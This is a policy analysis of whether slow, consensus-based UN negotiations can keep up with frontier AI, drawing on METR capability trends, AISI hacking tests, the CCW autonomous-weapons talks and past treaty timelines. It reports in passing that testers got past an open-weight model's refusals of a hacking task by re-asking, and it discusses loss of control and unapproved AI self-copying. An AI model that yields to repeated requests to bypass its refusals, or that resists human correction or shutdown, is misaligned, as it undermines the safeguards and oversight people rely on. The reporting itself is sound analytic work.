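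METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding and adds that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

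### Doublings per mandate

If a quantity doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over a UN mandate of T months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in one year and about a hundredfold in two. The table compares this with growth under METR's older estimate of seven months.

| Period | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
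|---|---|---|
| 7 months (longest gap between sessions of the second cyber OEWG) | 3.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years (a typical expert group) | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 5 years (the second OEWG's mandate) | 104,000-fold | 380-fold |

The last row is arithmetically correct but useless as a forecast. If AI can now complete tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, 104,000-fold growth would mean tasks of about four million hours, or some two thousand years of one person's work. Nobody could time a person on such a task, so the measure would have lost its meaning long before then. The result also depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The two columns differ by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of more than 270 after five.

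*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* presents four statistical models that fit METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts, so past data can't show which model to use for forecasting.

Even one-year forecasts are difficult. On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range extending to around 40. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, roughly the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Her forecast was too low, but a five-year extrapolation could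 be wrong by much more.

A weaker conclusion holds at either rate. Even the slower one gives elevenfold growth over a two-year mandate, so delegates can't assume that the systems in use when the group reports will resemble those they had in mind when the Assembly adopted the mandate, and they can't reliably predict what the later systems will be like. This is a problem for any text that depends on such a prediction, such as one that sets a level of ability at which a duty begins.

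### Which speed matters to a negotiator?

The issues diplomats negotiate can change faster or slower than time horizons and other test scores, and new kinds of risk tend to arrive in jumps. One of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. For a government worried about automated hacking, the first complete attack matters more than several earlier doublings of the time horizon that produced only partial attacks.

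This jump came from a later version of a model that AISI had already tested, so a government that reviewed only new releases would have missed it. But AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and AISI does not know how well the models would do against a protected company. Its trend line also does not predict when any particular danger will arise. The public record is also incomplete, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models and omits some of those.

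Deployment usually changes more slowly than test scores. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) also explains that people still choose the priorities and judge the results, and that research as a whole will probably speed up less than the company's figures show for coding and experiments. Norms on state behavior concern what governments do with AI, so the pace of deployment is a better guide for them than the pace of benchmark gains. Naam's data on real work, though flawed, reflect deployment better than METR's chart does.

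For rules about who may have a capability, the speed that matters is how quickly it reaches open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it permanently loses those options, because other people hold copies and can remove the safeguards. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

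AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On short tasks, the leading open model tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

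Open models can also be much cheaper to use. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model performed worse on these attacks than a Claude model released seven months earlier, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and its few longer attacks provide weaker evidence than the short tasks. AISI did little to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. AISI does not know whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026 as quickly as they matched earlier progress.

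AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. It is also roughly how long a few companies can control access to a new capability. The gap of four to seven months is less than half the time the 2014–15 expert group needed to produce the eleven cyber norms.

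## Is the consensus rule the cause of the delay?

The consensus rule may contribute to the delay, but it is probably not the only cause. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, governments working by consensus agreed on two treaties about nuclear accidents in five months. The UN later took five years to produce a convention on cybercrime, even though the rules allowed its negotiators to vote.

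Six cases give a rough test of how much the rule matters:

| Case | Decision rule | States taking part | Time to an agreed text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Consensus | 128 parties to the convention | No treaty after 12½ years (May 2014–November 2026) | Voluntary principles in 2019; more talks until 2028 |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed | Open to all UN members | 5 years (December 2019–December 2024) | Adopted without a vote; 40 ratifications needed |
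| Nuclear ban treaty | Two-thirds vote | 124 in the final vote | Under 7 months (December 2016–July 2017) | In force without any nuclear-armed state |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Agreement of all negotiators | 3 | 10 days (July 1963) | Ended most tests above ground |
| Nuclear accident conventions | Consensus | 62 at the drafting meeting | 5 months (April–September 1986) | Signed by both superpowers |
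| First General Assembly resolution on AI | Consensus, with a vote available | 193 | About 3 months (to March 2024) | General and non-binding |

The starting points are debatable. Formal talks on a test ban began in October 1958, and if we count from then, the negotiations took almost five years rather than ten days.

### Autonomous weapons under the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members add protocols on particular weapons. The most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold covers the talks for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group, and sympathizes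 with the treaty's supporters.

The talks began with an informal meeting of experts in May 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts took over in November 2017, three months late because some governments had not paid their share of the costs. Unlike the cyber groups of the same name, this group is open to every member of the convention. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. At a review conference in December 2021, many governments asked for a mandate to negotiate binding rules, but the members agreed only to continue the discussions.

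In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2023) recorded. Three years later, treaty supporters were hoping only to start negotiating one. The expert group made some progress on 5 September 2026, when nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A day earlier, Le Poidevin had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that American and Russian opposition put agreement in doubt.

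The members then met in Geneva on 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming chair of the responsible committee, suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028. But a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

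Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the draft's wording changed over the last two days of the conference. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand, and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still called on states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 both were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

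The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement to hold talks leaves open whether any new rules will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that she also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

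The consensus rule clearly contributed to the delay in this case. The 100 supporters made up more than two-thirds of the 128 members, so a two-thirds vote would probably have opened negotiations on a treaty. The rule also weakened the majority's demands, because supporters kept softening their text in the hope that Russia and the United States would accept it.

### The same dispute in the General Assembly

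No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee approved a resolution in 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The committee's vote was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), and 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions on 29 October 2026. The full Assembly usually confirms these results, and it adopted the 2025 text by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

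These votes are a useful check on the consensus talks. A government can't block anything by voting no in the Assembly, so a no vote probably reflects real opposition, not just a wish to gain bargaining power. Russia voted no in both 2024 and 2026. The United States is not among the opponents or the fifteen abstainers that Human Rights Watch (2024) lists for the Assembly's final vote in 2024, but it voted no in October 2026. So did Israel, which had abstained in 2024. Opposition had grown among the states that matter most, although the overall majority hardly changed.

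The majority could also have opened negotiations through the Assembly, as happened with the nuclear ban despite the objections of most nuclear powers. Instead, the October 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", which sent the question back to a forum where Russia could block it. The most likely reason is that many supporters want the countries that build these weapons to take part. Some of the 163 may also have voted for the resolution because it required little of them. After the November conference, some observers and former military officials argued that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW.

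Support can shrink when a resolution touches the interests of powerful states more directly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports two First Committee votes on 6 November 2025. The committee approved a resolution on military AI in general by 166 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, and one on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Opposition from the United States and Russia, the two most important objectors, didn't delay either text, but neither resolution obliges them to do anything.

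### The Cybercrime Convention: voting without speed

Russia proposed a UN cybercrime treaty, and the Assembly approved the project in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The pandemic then delayed the start. In May 2021 the Assembly decided that the negotiating committee could settle matters of substance by a two-thirds vote once it had exhausted efforts to reach consensus. The first substantive session opened in February 2022, more than two years after the vote to approve the project.

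The committee missed its deadline of February 2024 and finished that August. Its members had disagreed about which crimes to cover, how to protect human rights, and when police in one country could obtain data from another. A two-thirds majority could have ended these arguments sooner. But a cybercrime treaty is useful mainly because it helps police obtain evidence from abroad, so outvoting the countries where large technology companies keep their data would have made the treaty much less useful.

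The power to vote did help at the end. Iran asked for votes on deleting several human-rights safeguards, lost those votes, and then let the committee adopt the convention by consensus. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have held up the whole text. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

The UN Convention against Corruption suggests how long such work takes when relations are better. A similar committee, also free to vote, negotiated it between January 2002 and October 2003, taking about 21 months compared with 29 for the cybercrime talks. Both treaties are long and detailed, and governments had to check how each article would fit their own criminal law. Some of the five years were therefore due to the task itself, and more than two of them had passed before the cybercrime committee discussed any substance.

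After adoption, the convention also had to be ratified before it could take effect. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, where 72 states signed, including Russia and China but not the United States. It will enter into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification.

### Nuclear weapons and landmines: speed without the major powers

Formal negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty took about four weeks, in March and June–July 2017. Its supporters had prepared the ground at three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and in a UN working group in 2016. The Netherlands, which has American nuclear weapons on its territory, cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained.

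Voting shortened the talks, but such speed was possible largely because the governments with the strongest objections, those that would have had to give up weapons, stayed away. The negotiators did not have to settle how the United States and Russia would verify each other's disarmament, for example, and left much of the detail to later decisions.

Landmines are a closer comparison because governments dealt with the same weapon under two different rules. In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. That October Canada invited any willing government to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. States adopted the text in Oslo eleven months later, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States took part but left when it could not get exceptions, and neither Russia nor China joined.

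Leaving the consensus forum therefore produced a stronger treaty quickly. More than 160 states joined, and the treaty probably made mines less acceptable even to some governments outside it. But it never bound Russia, and in 2025, after relations with Russia had worsened, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would withdraw, citing the Russian threat.

### Fast agreements that included the major powers

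The Partial Test Ban Treaty had just three negotiating parties: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Radioactive fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened all three governments. The Americans and British had also drafted a partial ban in August 1962, which gave the negotiators a text to start from.

The main obstacle had been how many inspections each side would accept to detect secret underground tests. The negotiators avoided it by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They finished in Moscow in July 1963, ten days after they began, but all three countries kept testing underground until the early 1990s. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

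The Chernobyl conventions involved far more countries. Soviet authorities had said nothing publicly for two days while radioactive material spread across Europe. Experts from 62 states met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna on 21 July and finished two drafts within four weeks. One requires governments to report accidents that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how they request and offer help. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the experts already had much of the material.

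The 1986 conventions required relatively little of governments. They set no safety standards for reactors, and the duty to report did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Even so, they are strong evidence against the idea that consensus is always slow, because dozens of governments from both sides of the Cold War agreed to them within months.

The CCW has also acted quickly under the same consensus rule that governs its talks on autonomous weapons. Experts began preparing a review of the convention in 1994, and by October 1995 its members had agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Blinding lasers were a narrow category, armies did not yet depend on them, and the US Department of Defense had renounced them a month earlier. But autonomous weapons include a wide range of systems, and many governments already invest heavily in them.

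Consensus can work quickly on AI when the text is general. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024, after about three months of negotiations led by the United States. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, supports wider access for developing countries, and covers only non-military uses. It sets no binding limits on what governments or companies may build. Agreement came easily in part because the drafters had left out most of what the United States and China would have disputed.

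### What the fast cases have in common

The treaties of 1963, 1986 and 1995 each dealt with a narrow subject that governments had worked on before the final talks. Accidents or crises added pressure in the first two cases. In the 1963 test ban talks and the 1995 laser talks, one or two governments made agreement possible by changing their positions. None of these conditions depends on the voting rule.

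These cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they don't show that the same conditions will lead to success again. The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 were also a shock, and governments had far more nuclear law to build on than they had after Chernobyl. Switzerland proposed an amendment to make reactor safety standards stricter, but governments rejected it and settled for a non-binding declaration in February 2015, almost four years after the accident.

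Covid-19 was a much larger shock, but World Health Organization (WHO) members began work on a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and didn't adopt it until May 2025. They left the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines to a later annex. Shocks may make governments willing to negotiate, but they don't remove disputes over money or control. The link between shocks and speed would look even weaker if the sample included all the crises after which governments agreed on nothing.

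### From signature to entry into force

The wait between signature and entry into force depends heavily on how many governments must consent:

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Consents needed | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | September 1986 | 3 | 1 month |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | The 3 negotiating states | 2 months |
| Arms Trade Treaty | June 2013 | 50 | 1 year 7 months |
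| Convention against Corruption | December 2003 | 30 | 2 years |
| Nuclear ban treaty | September 2017 | 50 | 3 years 4 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | 65 | 4 years 3 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force |

How soon a treaty takes effect depends on more than the number of states that must join. The Arms Trade Treaty took effect much sooner than the nuclear ban treaty, though both had the same threshold. Under the 1986 notification convention, governments could consent to be bound by signature alone if their domestic law allowed it.

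The last row of the table shows that a treaty adopted by vote can still be held up if it gives particular states a veto over its entry into force. India blocked consensus on the comprehensive test ban treaty in Geneva in August 1996. Australia got around this by taking the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. But the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states on its list have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China, India and Russia, are not currently parties.

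A treaty can matter before it enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but only North Korea carried out announced nuclear test explosions between 1999 and 2025. Negotiators can also shorten the wait by setting a low threshold for entry into force, as in the 1986 conventions, or by letting governments apply parts of a treaty provisionally before then, as in the Arms Trade Treaty. For frontier AI, a low threshold would help only if the countries with leading developers were among the first to consent.

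### How much of the delay comes from the rule?

Whether the consensus rule is the cause depends on what governments are waiting for. If they want an autonomous weapons treaty among willing states, the rule probably explains most of the recent delay. Supporters might have started negotiating after the 2021 review conference if they could have outvoted the objectors, so the rule has delayed them by up to five years so far. Judging by the landmine treaty, they could then have finished in a year or two.

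If the aim is a treaty that also restrains Russia and the United States, the consensus rule explains much less of the delay. Both countries vote against negotiations even in the General Assembly, where they have no veto. A different rule in Geneva would have produced a treaty without them, as happened with landmines and nuclear weapons. Such a treaty might put pressure on them over time, but nobody can say how much or how soon.

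The consensus rule itself does cause some delay. It gives states a reason to prolong disputes over agendas and observers, as Russia's tactics in November showed, and it lets governments with minor objections hide behind a more determined opponent. It also gives a veto to states whose participation is not essential. In the cybercrime talks, for example, the other governments could do without Iran's agreement, and the right to vote let them proceed. The supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty could also do without Iran's agreement in 2013.

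The rule may also encourage disagreement, since governments can use a veto to win concessions and might drop some objections if they could be outvoted. We therefore can't say exactly how much of the delay comes from the rule and how much from the underlying dispute. Still, the slow cybercrime talks and the quick agreements on lasers and nuclear accidents suggest that the main powers' willingness to agree usually matters more than the rule.

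For frontier AI, the effect of a veto would depend on which country used it. If a country with no leading developers blocked a text that both the United States and China accepted, the consensus rule would be the cause of the delay, and supporters could reasonably take the text to a vote. If the United States or China objected to limits on its own developers, a vote could produce a text sooner, but that government could still choose not to apply it.

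## When would slow agreement be fatal, and when only costly?

Delay is fatal when an agreement comes too late to achieve its purpose. For instance, a ban on publishing a dangerous AI model does nothing about copies people have already downloaded. Delay is costly but not fatal when harm builds up while governments negotiate, but the eventual agreement still prevents further harm. It is harmless when nobody is much worse off for waiting.

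The argument that the UN's pace is fatal for frontier AI has four premises:

1. AI systems will gain a dangerous capability before governments agree on how to control it.
2. Nobody will be able to undo some of the harm that follows.
3. Nothing else will prevent that harm in the meantime.
4. Governments could have agreed earlier, and an earlier agreement would have prevented the harm.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Without the second, delay is only costly. Without the third, companies, national governments or smaller groups of states may protect people until the UN catches up. Without the fourth, governments could not have agreed any sooner, so the outcome may be just as bad, but a faster UN process would not have prevented it.

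### Will dangerous capabilities arrive first?

AI's hacking abilities have probably already outpaced the UN talks. In its final report of July 2025, the cyber working group noted that states needed to keep AI systems and their training data secure, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings. Less than nine months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which did far better on hacking tests than would have been expected from earlier trends.

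AI capabilities shown in tests have not necessarily caused harm, and experts disagree about how much AI has changed real attacks. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a report for the Paris Peace Forum, drew on experts who thought AI would make attacks faster, more frequent and possible for less skilled people, without soon changing their basic nature. France took much the same view in July 2026, according to the automatic transcripts of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Singapore had told the meeting a day earlier that AI was "fundamentally changing cyber operations", but its reasons were also speed, scale and easier access, so the two governments' views were closer than they sounded.

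Governments sometimes agree to ban a weapon before it is in use. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers came before armies depended on them. But in both cases, negotiators knew what they wanted to prevent. General-purpose AI is harder to anticipate, because developers learn some of a model's abilities only after training it. Anthropic (2026) restricted Mythos Preview because of capabilities it had observed in the finished model. Diplomats could not have written a rule for that model in advance, but they could have agreed on what a company should do after such a discovery.

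### Which harms cannot be undone?

Under the argument from irreversibility, a small chance of permanent harm can matter more than a large amount of temporary harm. Suppose a problem causes an amount of harm c each year until a rule takes effect. A delay of T years then causes c × T of harm. Now suppose instead that each year without a rule carries a probability p of a permanent disaster that a later agreement couldn't undo. The chance of avoiding it for T years is (1 − p)^T. A five-year delay therefore carries a risk of about 5% if p is 1%, and about 41% if p is 10%.

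Nobody knows p for frontier AI, and the calculation overstates the agreement's benefit by assuming it would reduce the risk to zero, which no voluntary norm would do. Still, the calculation shows why the two kinds of delay need different treatment. Governments can compensate for a late rule on fraud by enforcing it harder, but no later effort can undo a permanent harm that a rule came too late to prevent.

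The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in 1974, using the example of building on a natural area. When a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. For AI, this is a reason to postpone irreversible steps, such as publishing a model, but not to postpone rules, unless they are also hard to reverse.

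A country as a whole can recover from most cyber damage. In June 2025, criminals encrypted Tonga's national health records and forced hospitals back to pen and paper, but the country restored its systems with help from partners. The same kind of attack can still kill people, and Vanuatu told the July session that a malicious incident during a cyclone or earthquake would cost lives.

Two AI cases come closer to permanent harm for everyone. One is publishing a model's weights, though the harm depends on what the model can do. The other is loss of control, where an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't correct it or switch it off. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) considers the lack of agreed limits on "uncontrollable and uncontainable AI" the main gap at the global level. Whether such systems will ever exist is disputed,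 and the second premise is much weaker if they won't.

Caution can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies because a rule delayed a new drug. People who want to slow AI down have to count such losses as well.

Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions usually require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. This strengthens the case that slow agreement could be fatal, because governments can learn from a crisis only if they survive it with the power to act. If the first serious loss of control over AI were permanent, governments could not respond by creating new institutions as they usually have.

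### Mythos Preview and the UN calendar

The third premise, that nothing else fills the gap, did not hold up well in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure widely used software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explains that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

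The British government's testers confirmed that the change was real. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models". Meanwhile, the UN's permanent cyber forum, the Global Mechanism, was still organising itself:

| Date in 2026 | Frontier AI and reactions to it | UN cyber forum |
|---|---|---|
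| 30–31 March | | Organisational session ends without an agenda for July |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | Companies, charities and academics can start applying to attend |
| Later in the spring | AISI reports its test results | States have until 20 May to object to applicants |
| June | | Chair holds consultations on the agenda and objections |
| 20–24 July | By now, five countries' cyber agencies have issued a joint warning and Germany has decided to set up an AI security institute | States adopt the agenda and hold the first substantive session |
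| 7–11 December | | Thematic groups meet for the first time (scheduled) |

The substantive session opened 104 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The thematic groups, which are supposed to do the detailed work, are due to start eight months after the announcement. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November, before the groups first met.

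The forum spent part of those 104 days on who could attend. Objections from eight governments excluded 50 organisations from the formal sessions, and Russia alone blocked 43 of them. Russia replied that these groups had made unfounded political accusations about cyberattacks. The UN transcript of the opening shows that delegates then adopted the agenda in moments and without objection, after weeks of consultations.

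### What governments said in July

Governments had noticed the change by the time they met. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* lists AI-driven risks among the concerns delegates raised in March, before the Mythos announcement. Vanuatu said in July that the trend had "only steepened" in the four months since. South Korea pointed out that frontier models had transformed the threat since the working group's report the previous year. The EU (2026) warned that attackers were using new AI models to exploit previously unknown software flaws almost as soon as someone found them.

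China said, without naming Mythos Preview, that a new generation of models from "certain AI companies" had caused global concern and turned a theoretical risk into a real one. It asked countries to consider global standards and a global system for testing large models. It also criticised the alternative, which it described as governance by private companies and small circles of states.

Türkiye made the most detailed proposal, suggesting shared risk assessments, voluntary norms for developing and deploying highly capable models, rules on access to the most sensitive capabilities, and exchanges of information about incidents. Switzerland saw no need for new norms on AI because the existing ones do not depend on a particular technology. Estonia said the forum was not the place to negotiate rules on AI governance, though it should deal with AI's effects on cyber threats. In its statement on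 threats, the United States did not mention AI, called for states to carry out the eleven existing norms, and ruled out a binding agreement.

The transcripts suggest that noticing the change was not the main problem, since dozens of countries described it in similar terms within two days. But they did not agree on whether the forum should respond with anything new, and in July they had not even settled what the December groups would discuss. Several delegations wanted to start with ransomware and critical infrastructure, while South Africa and Italy asked for AI to be on the list. China objected that letting the chair pick the topics with the most support would amount to a vote.

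### Who filled the gap, and for whom?

Anthropic, AISI and national cyber agencies all acted before the UN forum discussed the matter. Canada told the July meeting that its cyber agency and those of the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand had urged governments and companies to strengthen ordinary security and use frontier models for defence. The UN's absence was not fatal in this case, largely because one company chose to wait.

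One company's restraint is weak protection, because it delays the danger only briefly if a competitor decides differently. Other developers were close behind Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, half Mythos Preview's success rate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Public bodies can also change course. Chesterman notes that within two years of the first AI safety summit in 2023, Britain and the United States had both renamed their AI safety institutes, and the 2025 summit had dropped safety from its title.

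The protection was also uneven. All eleven partners that Anthropic named at the launch are based in the United States, although the company has since let security teams apply for access at three levels. In July, France warned of a new divide between those who have the strongest models, or can test them independently, and everyone else. Algeria feared that the digital divide would become "a security divide". Smaller arrangements on AI leave out many of the same countries. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted seven leading initiatives outside the UN and found that only seven countries belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred belonged to none.

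For countries like these, slow agreement was costly but not fatal. An arrangement for sharing warnings and defensive tools would have been useful in April and will still be useful next year, but these countries are more exposed until they have one.

### Could governments have acted earlier?

The fourth premise faces the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Chesterman gives an example of regulating too early and one of regulating too late: the United States restricted stem-cell research in 2001 and fell behind, while governments left social media largely alone for two decades and are now struggling with its harms.

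The "evidence dilemma" is a version of the same problem for AI. Rice and Lindsey Curtet take the term from the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which is separate from the work of the UN's Scientific Panel. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared. Rice and Lindsey Curtet add that poor information sharing makes the problem worse. Governments could improve that sharing by requiring companies to report what they find.

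Collingridge was mainly concerned that control would become more expensive the longer people waited. With AI, the chance to act could disappear altogether, for example when a developer publishes a model's weights.

Collingridge advised decision-makers who act early to prefer choices they can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. A government can repeal a duty to report dangerous test results, but it cannot undo the publication of a powerful model. This difference is probably the best reason to act early on irreversible steps despite the lack of evidence.

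Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, recalls that at the Summit of the Future in September 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution. He considers AI a fast-moving problem on which there is less consensus and less willingness to coordinate than on climate change.

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly, more than 200 prominent figures, including scientists and politicians, publicly called for an international agreement on AI "red lines" by the end of 2026. They wanted clear, strongly enforced bans on uses and behaviours too dangerous to allow in any circumstances, such as giving AI control over nuclear weapons or letting AI systems copy themselves without human approval. Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States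 rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

With less than four weeks to go, governments have not reached such an agreement. In 2026, Chesterman still described the absence of red lines as the central gap. Countries have made some progress on one of the proposed limits, keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, although the United States and Russia opposed the First Committee's 2025 resolution on the subject. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, considers banning harms more promising than banning particular AI techniques. The difficulty is defining the harms precisely enough.

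Fifteen months is a short time for any treaty, so the missed deadline does not prove that agreement was impossible. But the United States refused within days, so extra meetings would probably not have helped. Chesterman sees signs, however, that worries about cybersecurity after Mythos Preview were changing attitudes by mid-2026. A frightening demonstration may have some of the same effect as a crisis without the damage.

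### The case for taking time

One argument for slow talks is that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write and had time to understand. Oman told the July session that it had adopted the eleven cyber norms in 2026 and built them into its national strategy, eleven years after a group of twenty experts agreed on them. A quick agreement among a few powers would have given Oman less reason to join.

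Early rules can also preserve early mistakes. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act dates from 1984, when few people used networked computers. Chesterman points out that, read literally, it made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by prison. A UN text would be especially hard to correct, since any state could block the change.

Some needs hardly change as AI improves, so work on them has lasting value even if it takes years. Officials in two countries will still need to know whom to call during a cyberattack, and hospitals will still need protection. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the July session that cybersecurity was one of the areas where states had regularly found consensus, even as relations between them worsened.

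Rice and Lindsey Curtet build on this experience in proposing cyber policy as a model for governing AI risks. They argue that international law and existing cyber agreements already apply. They also offer a five-step method for deciding whether a new risk needs a new framework or an adapted one. For new rules, they recommend mandatory reviews and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it. They concede that global governance is "costly and slow" and unsuitable for problems that need a quick response.

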